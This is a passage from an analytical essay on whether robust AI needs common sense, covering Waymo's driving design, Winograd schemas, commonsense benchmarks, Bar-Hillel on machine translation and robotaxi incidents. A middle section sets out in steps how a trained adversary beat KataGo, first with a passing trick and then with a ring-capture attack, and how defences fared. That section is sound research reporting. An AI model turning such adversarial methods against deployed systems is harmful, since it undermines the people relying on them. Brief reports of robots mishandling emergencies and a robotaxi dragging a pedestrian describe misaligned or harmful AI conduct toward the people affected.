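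Waymo calls these signals "hints". It found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive by themselves. The teacher models are also too big to run in a car, so the company distils them into smaller student models with a similar structure. The separate layer that checks each proposed path is partly a learned system. The main model gives it something definite to check by producing an explicit description of objects and roads as well as a path.

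The design therefore relies partly on the second view and partly on the third. Inherited knowledge helps choose the path, and hard limits apply whether or not that knowledge helped. But the limits would not always replace it. If the vision-language model missed the fire, a check for collisions and traffic violations might well approve a path close to the burning vehicle, since the lane is clear and legal. Neither of Waymo's descriptions includes a measurement of how much the vision-language model contributes to safety. They show that a company with a great deal of driving experience considers general knowledge worth having, but not that its cars need it to be robust.

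Other companies rely more heavily on a single network. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (August 2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The companies say these systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car cannot refresh to get a better answer.

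This objection is mainly about checking, since Thirumalai could accept that an end-to-end network has plenty of common sense and still want something to catch its failures. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument, because the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Axios considers the debate open because rapid progress in AI could still produce a faster route.

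### The Winograd schemas

It is hard to tell whether a language model has common sense or has found some other way to the right answer. In 2010, Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to tell the two apart, using *Winograd schemas*, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, changing what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader apparently has to know how objects fit into containers.

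Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern tried to exclude shortcuts from the Winograd Schema Challenge. They disallowed a sentence pair about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills cannot be pregnant. They also disallowed a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because it is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test would use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so that a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" would be right only half the time. People score about 95 percent on the test.

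For several years the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on a preliminary round of similar pronoun problems taken from books and magazines. Most of the others used hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance. Researchers then tried language models with general pretraining. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 percent.

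Davis, Morgenstern, Kocijan, Marcus and Thomas Lukasiewicz later reviewed this success and were not persuaded that the models had common sense. Some of the sentences were easier than intended. If a tree crashes through the roof and someone has to get "it" repaired, the roof is the obvious answer because people often repair roofs. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, but these explain only a little of the success, since a program that solved them and guessed the rest would score about 57 percent. Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments in which models did significantly worse after researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the test and for answers that had leaked into the training text.

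Kocijan and colleagues' main complaint is that the skill is narrow. A person who understands that a trophy can be too big for a suitcase can use the same knowledge to pack a box or plan how to load a van, but a model fine-tuned on pronoun questions may be able to use it only for pronouns. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding, and Kocijan and colleagues now say that he was right.

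But this verdict weakens the case that common sense is necessary. Either the models used common sense on the schemas, and at least some of it came from pretraining, or they succeeded without it on a task that experts had chosen because it seemed to demand common sense. Kocijan and colleagues accept the second explanation and call their earlier assumption a mistake. They still think self-driving cars need common sense, because near-perfect performance is so important in driving, but the schemas are a reason for caution about any claim that a task must require common sense because people use it.

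### How current models do

In their late 2024 essay, Davis and Marcus wrote that hopes for reliable common sense to "emerge" from large collections of data had proved unrealistic "again and again". Models have improved a great deal since then.

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* introduces a test of 213 six-option questions about space, time, social situations and trick wording. A model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading model in 2024, scored 41.7 percent. By September 2026 the title was out of date. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5, compared with 83.7 for people. The human score comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. Its margin of error is about five points either way, so the models are roughly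 level with these people.

A high score on a commonsense test does not guarantee success on a related task. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared 23 older open-weight models on four well-known commonsense tests and eight tasks that call for unstated everyday knowledge. After controlling for model size and general ability, they found that the tests consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the tasks, such as working out what a person with a false belief will do. The tests were poor predictors of whether a model would detect sarcasm.

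The best-known failure of 2026 involves a question that spread on social media in February. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reported that only five models gave the right answer, to drive, in all ten attempts. Most recommended walking because the distance was short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but still recommended walking. Of 10,000 people, only 71.5 percent chose to drive.

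Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated whether models that get such questions right have understood them. A model that always recommends driving would pass the car-wash test. It would fail if the person only wanted to buy a gift card there, because then the car can stay at home. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, and defined a model's *selectivity* as

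S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often it chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that option when the requirement has gone. A model that ignores the edit scores zero. These are some of the results from July 2026, with S calculated before rounding.

| Tested | p(A) | p(R) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
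| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The strongest models almost never missed a requirement that applied. They more often acted on one that did not apply. The exception was questions like the original, where some object has to be at the destination. When someone wanted new tyres fitted to their car across the street, the models recommended driving only 46 percent of the time on average. The famous failure therefore persisted in July, although most related failures had become rare. The study did not include Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

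An experiment with seven open-weight models suggests that the mistake arises because the need for the car influences a model's answer without determining it. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, the distance would make no difference. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the balance towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven models switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

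### Where text is thin

The most direct objection to the third view is that people rarely write down what everyone knows. Lenat described common sense to Communications of the ACM as tens of millions of rules of thumb that are "almost never explicitly communicated". One reason is that people leave the normal case unstated, as in McCarthy's bird-cage example. Training text may therefore cover the most basic common-sense facts least. People rarely write that they had their car with them at the car wash, but they often advise walking short distances. The results for tyres and car washes fit this explanation, though neither Wunderlich nor Li and colleagues measured how often training text mentions the relevant facts.

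Supporters of the third view can reply that an unstated fact still affects what people write, as the phrases about old and new houses show. Images and video also show much that people never put into words, including cars inside car washes. And a model can sometimes apply general knowledge to a case that nobody has described, as COMET did with the kindling.

Evidence also suggests that models often fail to apply commonsense facts they have already learned. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that hide an impossible task among numbers, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. These results understate how well models do in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had got wrong. The researchers then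 took answers in which a model had identified the problem but continued anyway, and asked four of the models about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90 percent of the new answers were right. In *BrainBench* (2026), the best of eight models scored 80.3 percent on 100 brainteasers that people find trivial. The paper similarly attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work, rather than to a lack of world knowledge.

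The follow-up by Wu and colleagues covered only cases in which the model had already noticed something wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 showed no sign of noticing in 31.1 percent of its answers, and in some of those it may have lacked the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether the task was feasible considerably raised the scores of the two models they tried. But every task in their test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. When Li and colleagues used their matched pairs to test three comparable instructions on four models, only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and the improvement was slight.

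Even if the reply succeeds, a model that has a fact and does not apply it still has commonsense knowledge without common sense, in Brachman and Levesque's terms. Task-specific systems may be especially prone to this, because they often run a general model under long instructions about the job. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a short set of instructions for structured reasoning, and the model was right in all 100 attempts. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one and six of 20 with the other. This is one question and one model, but it suggests that a general model's score when tested alone may be a poor predictor of how it will do inside a product.

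The newest models have a related weakness in a setting closer to the waiter robot's. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall scores in *LUDIUS*. Across the models tested, the most common safety failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without fetching a responsible adult who was at home.

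## What Go and machine translation show about the cause of failures

When a machine makes a mistake that no person would make, people usually blame a lack of common sense. McCarthy explained MYCIN's cholera advice this way, and Mitchell gave the same explanation for the Tesla that braked for a billboard. This explanation is less convincing if machines make equally absurd mistakes on tasks where everyday knowledge wouldn't help.

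The board game Go is a good test case because knowledge of parades, insects or dirty glasses does not help anyone play it. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the group by occupying the last of them.

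### A program trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for its weaknesses by training a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but not inspect the numbers inside. Because the adversary began by playing at random, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

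A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against a KataGo that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a hard rule that KataGo could not pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

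They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a far worse weakness. The adversary starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere and builds a huge lead. Then the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

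Go programs search possible continuations before each move, and this search is measured in *visits*. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions that KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a better move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

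The adversary is bad at Go. A novice among the researchers beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it had a beginner's ranking. It had learned one trick, which people can learn too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine even won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

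### Why a ring of stones is hard for KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself caused the failures by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring but kept the best moves and the liberties the same and changed the score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

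David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion of the online article *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passed information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way for it to count a group's liberties would be to keep a running total. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from the east adds one liberty of its own and passes four to the west. This gives the right answer for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can come back round and include the same liberties again. If the ring has six liberties and the count goes round twice, the total is twelve, and a group in danger of capture looks safe.

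Counting correctly requires keeping track of which points have already been included, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings of the dangerous kind occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the wrong method gives the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of games, and training offers almost no reward for replacing it. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly what had happened.

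The flaw hardly matters in ordinary play. Even if KataGo lost every game that contained such a ring, it would lose fewer than one game in a thousand that way. But *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) points out that a straightforward strategy reliably creates these positions, though they are rare in human games. Handling nearly all ordinary games is therefore little protection against an opponent who chooses the positions. Self-driving cars, unlike spam filters, mostly don't face such opponents, so a 97 percent loss rate in Go is very weak evidence of how often a car would crash.

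### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others against newly trained adversaries. The second defence was nine rounds of training, in each of which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a *vision transformer*, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

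| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | New ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
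| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed, though the first two made KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attack in the table won only 4 percent of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. After the nine rounds, however, the program lost 66 percent of its games to the undefended KataGo it had started from.

The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If the failures came only from passing counts between neighbours, a transformer should have avoided them, because it does not work that way. The other part of the explanation, the shortage of examples, still stands. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, noted that fights involving rings differ in a huge number of ways, such as the size of the ring and whether the group inside it is alive. Practice games explore ordinary fights fairly well, but too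 little of what the network learns there carries over to rings. An adversary needs to find only one or two of the remaining gaps. Tseng and colleagues observed that the differences between attacks seem slight to people and do not make the attacks harder for people to defend against.

In the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal. But Wu found that the network's outputs in these positions did not vary with the version of the rule in force. The program had the relevant information and did not apply it, much like a waiter robot that has an entry about insects in its memory but does not use it.

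Later work has reduced the weakness further. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines the two designs and cuts the ring attack's average success from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But it was tested against an existing attack, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues studied also did well until someone trained a new attack. KataGo moved its main training run to transformer networks in August 2026. These networks play better than their predecessors, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable to ring attacks, so they may be too.

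### What the Go results rule out

KataGo makes mistakes that no competent person would make in Go, where everyday knowledge is useless. So an absurd mistake is not enough to show that a machine lacks common sense. This weakens critics' use of such mistakes as evidence for premise 4, the claim that only common sense works in general. KataGo's losses resemble the mistakes these critics cite, but knowing about parades or dirty glasses would not have prevented those losses.

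Common sense alone therefore cannot eliminate brittleness. A network that learns to drive may also pick up a method that works on nearly all its training data but fails at a particular shape of junction or arrangement of headlights. Adding everyday knowledge about people and objects would not fix that flaw.

This does not refute premise 4, because its supporters can agree that a robust system needs other things besides common sense. The results also don't support the engineers who would rather use substitutes. The rule against early passing was a hard limit of the sort they recommend, and it worked perfectly until the next adversary exploited a different weakness. Training KataGo on more rare cases mostly protected it against those same cases.

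One substitute, caution, worked better than might be expected. While training the adversary, Wang and colleagues noticed that an early, weaker version of KataGo survived some attacks that defeated the later one. Their Go expert thought this was because the early version played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. It still lost a fair number of games. But a player with a large lead can waste some moves and still win, just as a car can usually slow down without much harm when a scene looks odd, and neither has to understand the danger for the caution to help.

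### The beginner's advantage

Defenders of common sense can reasonably reply that people see the threat at once. Wang and colleagues judged that even someone who had played for a few months or less might find the moves that save the ring. Tseng and colleagues put an amateur's chance of defending against the attacks at virtually 100 percent, because capturing the small group inside the ring is usually enough. Even an amateur who has never seen such a position only needs to know what a liberty is and be able to apply that to a group of any shape. On this account, KataGo lacks the general reasoning that people also use at a stuck traffic light.

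The reply has some force, since it identifies a single ability that would help in both places. But it shifts the argument away from common sense as Brachman and Levesque define it, which draws on everyday knowledge. Liberties in Go are not everyday knowledge, and if the term covered any sound reasoning, the claim that robust systems need common sense would be trivial. At least part of what the amateur does, counting liberties, also takes no common sense. A few lines of code can count them correctly for any shape, provided the code marks points already counted. Exact counts might still not be enough to protect KataGo, because judging a fight takes more than counting.

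This comparison also gives the amateur some help. Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person who took over would consistently and deliberately do substantially better. None of their Go programs met that standard. But an all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the standard does not test whether people would have known when to step in. Professionals had been using KataGo to analyse their games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before a program found them. Although people can easily deal with a threatened ring when they see one, they did not work out in advance that KataGo would fail to.

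### The box in the pen

Go requires no everyday knowledge, but translation seemed to require it almost from the start. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a short story in which little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." A "pen" can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages use different words for the two. Any reader knows that the sentence refers to the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation, claimed that no existing or imaginable program could determine this.

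Others in the field expected context to settle such cases. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, argued that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for intelligent readers, who already know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story never mentions these sizes, so a machine could process all of it, or a whole book, and still lack that knowledge.

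In "The pen was in the inkstand", the nearby words correctly suggest a writing pen. "The inkstand was in the pen" contains the same words, so a method that looks only at which words occur together will choose a writing pen again, although the inkstand would not fit in one.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

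His practical conclusion was more moderate than his title. He did not know how often such sentences occurred, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they sometimes occurred, anyone who promised work as good as a qualified translator's would need a person to correct the output. He wanted researchers to accept this and build useful systems that combined machines with human editors, instead of waiting for full automation. In effect, he held that high-quality translation required everyday knowledge, which a person should supply. Bar-Hillel (1962) was more pessimistic, and considered it quite certain that unaided machines would never approach qualified translators, even on scientific and technical texts.

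He also saw why an editor might not be enough. One way to reduce ambiguity is a glossary for each specialism, which gives every term its usual meaning in that field. For chemistry papers, the glossary would define "mole" as a unit of quantity, which is almost always right. But if one sentence is about a mole that dug up the experimental plot, the machine may produce a fluent but wrong translation, and an editor who sees only the translation has no reason to suspect it. People are also less likely to look for such exceptions when the glossary is more reliable.

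Bar-Hillel was already warning about long tails, too. Cutting the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty can still leave four words with three possible translations each. He called mistaking this for most of the work a case of the "80% fallacy". He thought the last 20 percent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few percent could never be done.

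### The electrician and the telephone

More than half a century later, machine translation was in daily use, but Davis and Marcus thought that Bar-Hillel's problem remained. On 9 June 2015 they used Google Translate to put some English sentences into German, which uses *arbeiten* for people who are working and *funktionieren* for machines that are working. The program used the right verb for "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". When they put more words between the subject and the verb, it wrongly used *funktionieren* for "The electrician that came to fix the telephone is working" and *arbeiten* for "The telephone on the desk is working".

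They explained that in Google's texts the German for "electrician" often appeared near the German for "labouring", and the German for "telephone" near the German for "functioning". This gave the system what they called a statistical proxy for common sense, which worked in the simple sentences and failed in the longer ones. They were careful not to conclude too much from one test, because the same query could get different results minutes apart and individual translations changed quickly.

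The test clearly shows a proxy failing, but it is weaker evidence that translation needs world knowledge than Bar-Hillel's sentence is. Grammar alone shows that the electrician is the one working, whatever he came to fix. A system that found the subject of the verb and then used the same statistics about electricians would get every sentence in the test right. The 2015 system's errors may therefore have come more from poor grammatical analysis than from a lack of common sense.

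Google began to replace that system in 2016 with neural networks that process each sentence as a whole, and general language models now also translate. Models that score about as well as people on a test of everyday reasoning are unlikely to mistranslate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box in the playpen. They have also become good at the Winograd schemas, which pose the same kind of problem. To translate the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" is *il* (the trophy) or *elle* (the suitcase). A correct translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence would prove little now, because people have been quoting it with the answer for over sixty years.

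Models are most likely to mistranslate sentences in which a word's much more common meaning is the wrong one, such as the sentence about the mole. If models weigh clues in translation as they did in the car-wash question, they will translate an unusual meaning correctly when the context strongly supports it, but will sometimes default to the usual meaning when the context offers only one subtle clue.

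### Two readings of the progress

Bar-Hillel argued that translating some sentences requires knowing how big things are, and that a machine cannot have that knowledge. If machines now translate such sentences reliably, at least one of these claims was wrong, and people disagree about which.

On one reading, translation never needed commonsense knowledge. A system that processes enough text well enough can use clues in it to choose the right word without understanding boxes or playpens. Kocijan and colleagues came to this view of the Winograd schemas. If it also holds for translation, then common sense was unnecessary even for a task about as open as any, since it covers everything people write about. That would seriously weaken the practical claim that engineers cannot do without common sense.

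On the other reading, translation did require the knowledge, and the machines learned it. Bar-Hillel was right about what translation requires and wrong only in thinking the encyclopedia impossible to build. Training on a large part of everything ever written produced something like one, along with some ability to infer what it did not contain. Progress in translation would then support the third view, that general training supplies common sense, and would not count against the claim that common sense is necessary.

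Another possibility is that average translation quality has risen while these sentences are too rare to affect it much. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 depends on such knowledge and a system gets half of those wrong. That is one such error in 20,000 sentences, too few to show up in any overall measure of quality. A court might notice such errors, though a restaurant with a translated menu never would. To learn anything about the two readings, researchers have to test the rare sentences separately.

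### Telling the readings apart

The two readings make different predictions when the usual associations of words and the facts about the world disagree. Take "The ink was in the pen" and "The filing cabinet was in the pen". Ink and filing cabinets both belong in offices, so a system that relies on associations should choose a writing pen in both. A system that uses the sizes of things should choose an enclosure for the filing cabinet. With many such pairs, researchers could calculate

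S = p(enclosure | large object) − p(enclosure | small object)

which is the selectivity measure from the car-wash research applied to translation. If a system chose an enclosure for 95 percent of the large objects and 5 percent of the small ones, S would be 0.90. If the figures were 10 and 5 percent, S would be 0.05, and the system would be responding to something other than size. The objects should include some that the researchers have made up, such as a "brod", which the text describes as a stapler the size of a wardrobe. No earlier text can have taught the system where people keep brods.

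A system with a high score might still have learned about sizes only in a way that helps it choose between words, so the same objects should also appear in other tasks. Someone who knows how big a brod is can say whether it will fit through a cat flap or into the back of a van. If a model makes mistakes about the same objects in translation and in packing, it probably uses the same knowledge for both.

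Changing the model's knowledge would be an even more convincing test. Researchers could train a model on documents in which a brod is really the size of a grain of rice, with no translations among them, and see whether the model then chooses a different word for "pen". If it does, it was using the knowledge to translate. If it gives the new size when asked but translates as before, it had the knowledge but didn't use it to translate, which supports the first reading. Wang and colleagues used a similar approach to study KataGo's internal activity. When they broke the ring by changing one stone, the activity in a few parts of one layer changed sharply, and training against the attack had altered the same parts. They did not claim to have found the root of the problem, but changing one fact and observing what else changes would suit a translation model equally well.

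Even if a translation system has and uses this knowledge, the knowledge may be like KataGo's method of counting liberties, which is correct in more than 99.9 percent of games. A learned sense of size could be right about nearly every object that people write about and wrong about a few, and ordinary translation would almost never reveal the errors. A translation agency considering working without editors would therefore learn more from testing the system on a few hundred deliberately difficult sentences than on a million from its usual work.

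## What robotaxis show about rare situations

Crash rates over hundreds of millions of ordinary miles show how robotaxis perform on average, and a few well-documented incidents show how they handle situations that are difficult for them. This evidence helps show whether data, hard limits and fallbacks can make a system robust enough for public streets. Most of it comes from Waymo, which publishes detailed crash figures and has had to explain several failures in recall filings.

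### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes involving a death or serious injury. That is a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes. Given a count of three, we can be 95 percent confident that the fleet's true rate is no more than about nine crashes over that distance, which would still be 85 percent below the human figure.

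For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82 percent. It varies a lot by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes, which include those where somebody runs into a stopped robotaxi. It is largest in single-vehicle crashes and at intersections, where human drivers speed, look at their phones, or drive drunk or half asleep. Much of Waymo's advantage therefore probably comes from doing ordinary things consistently, not from handling strange situations well.

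The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of the miles that passenger vehicles drive on surface streets. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars spend the most time, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32 percent of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not make this correction for serious crashes. Both the human and Waymo figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

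Waymo's measured improvement over human drivers depends on the human benchmark. Its injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rates are 6.71 and 1.95. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71 percent lower in Phoenix.

The journal Traffic Injury Prevention accepted an earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, after peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into eleven types and matched the human records to the vehicles, roads and places in Waymo's service. According to Waymo, the study found 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. These results have hardly changed, although the mileage is now almost five times as large. The research is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that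 the government publishes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Crash rates leave out many roads and some kinds of harm. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, where some of Waymo's worst mistakes of 2026 took place. To match police records, Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touches its car. The statistics therefore exclude a collision between two other drivers swerving around a stalled robotaxi, or an ambulance arriving late because of one.

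A low average crash rate can also hide poor performance in rare situations. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 10 crashes in ordinary situations and 0.1 in unusual ones, while a robotaxi has 0.5 in ordinary situations and 1 in unusual ones. The robotaxi has ten times as many crashes as people in unusual situations, but 85 percent fewer overall. A passenger who cares only about getting home uninjured should choose the robotaxi.

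Waymo's service is robust if the standard is average harm on city streets, and people who favour substitutes for common sense can fairly cite it as their best example. However, they cannot credit those substitutes alone, because the cars also use a vision-language model. Critics can reply that average harm is weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so it meets a once-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week. The incidents are examples of what can happen in such situations.

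### A fallback that did harm

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a crash is usually a good fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. In a recall filing the next month, Cruise explained that its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side collision, but in this crash the car should have stayed still. Cruise changed the software to keep the car still in similar cases, but California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

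The immediate cause was a failure of perception. Supporters of common sense can argue that a human driver would have acted safely even with the same poor view. A driver who sees a pedestrian fall in front of the car and then loses sight of her will suspect that she is underneath, and would not move the car, whatever direction the impact seemed to come from.

A crude limit would also have helped. The car could stay still after any contact with a person until somebody had looked underneath. This requires the car to detect that it has hit someone, but not to locate them. It would also block lanes more often after minor bumps, which engineers wrote the pulling-over rule to prevent.

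The general vision-language monitors described earlier are too slow to steer a car, but a car that has already stopped after a crash can usually wait for an answer before it moves again. A slow model may therefore be easier to use for checking a fallback than for driving, provided the cameras capture what matters.

Any calculation that counts a stop or a pull-over as a success will miss failures like this one, in which the system used its fallback but lacked the information to detect that the fallback was dangerous.

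### The night the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Some blocked emergency vehicles. The mayor called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon.

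The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At some signals, a car would ask remote staff to confirm that its choice was safe. The staff advise the car but do not steer it, and it normally proceeds after they reply. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the street for a reply.

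Experts at first suspected other causes, and some told Axios that the blackout might have cut the mobile network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considered that possibility and another, that the staff had answered but the cars had rejected every suggestion. Waymo's account is the only one from inside the company, and Waymo has an obvious interest in how people see the event. But a backlog does not flatter the company, and the explanation agrees with what Phil Koopman had already told Fortune. Koopman saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many robotaxis at once, and he thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started.

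The event resembles Brachman and Levesque's story of the car at the stuck light, but it had a different cause. Their car waits because it cannot detect that the light is broken. Waymo's cars could detect that the signals were out and had the right response ready, so on this comparison they lacked remote helpers rather than common sense. A helper could probably have dealt with Brachman and Levesque's single light in a minute.

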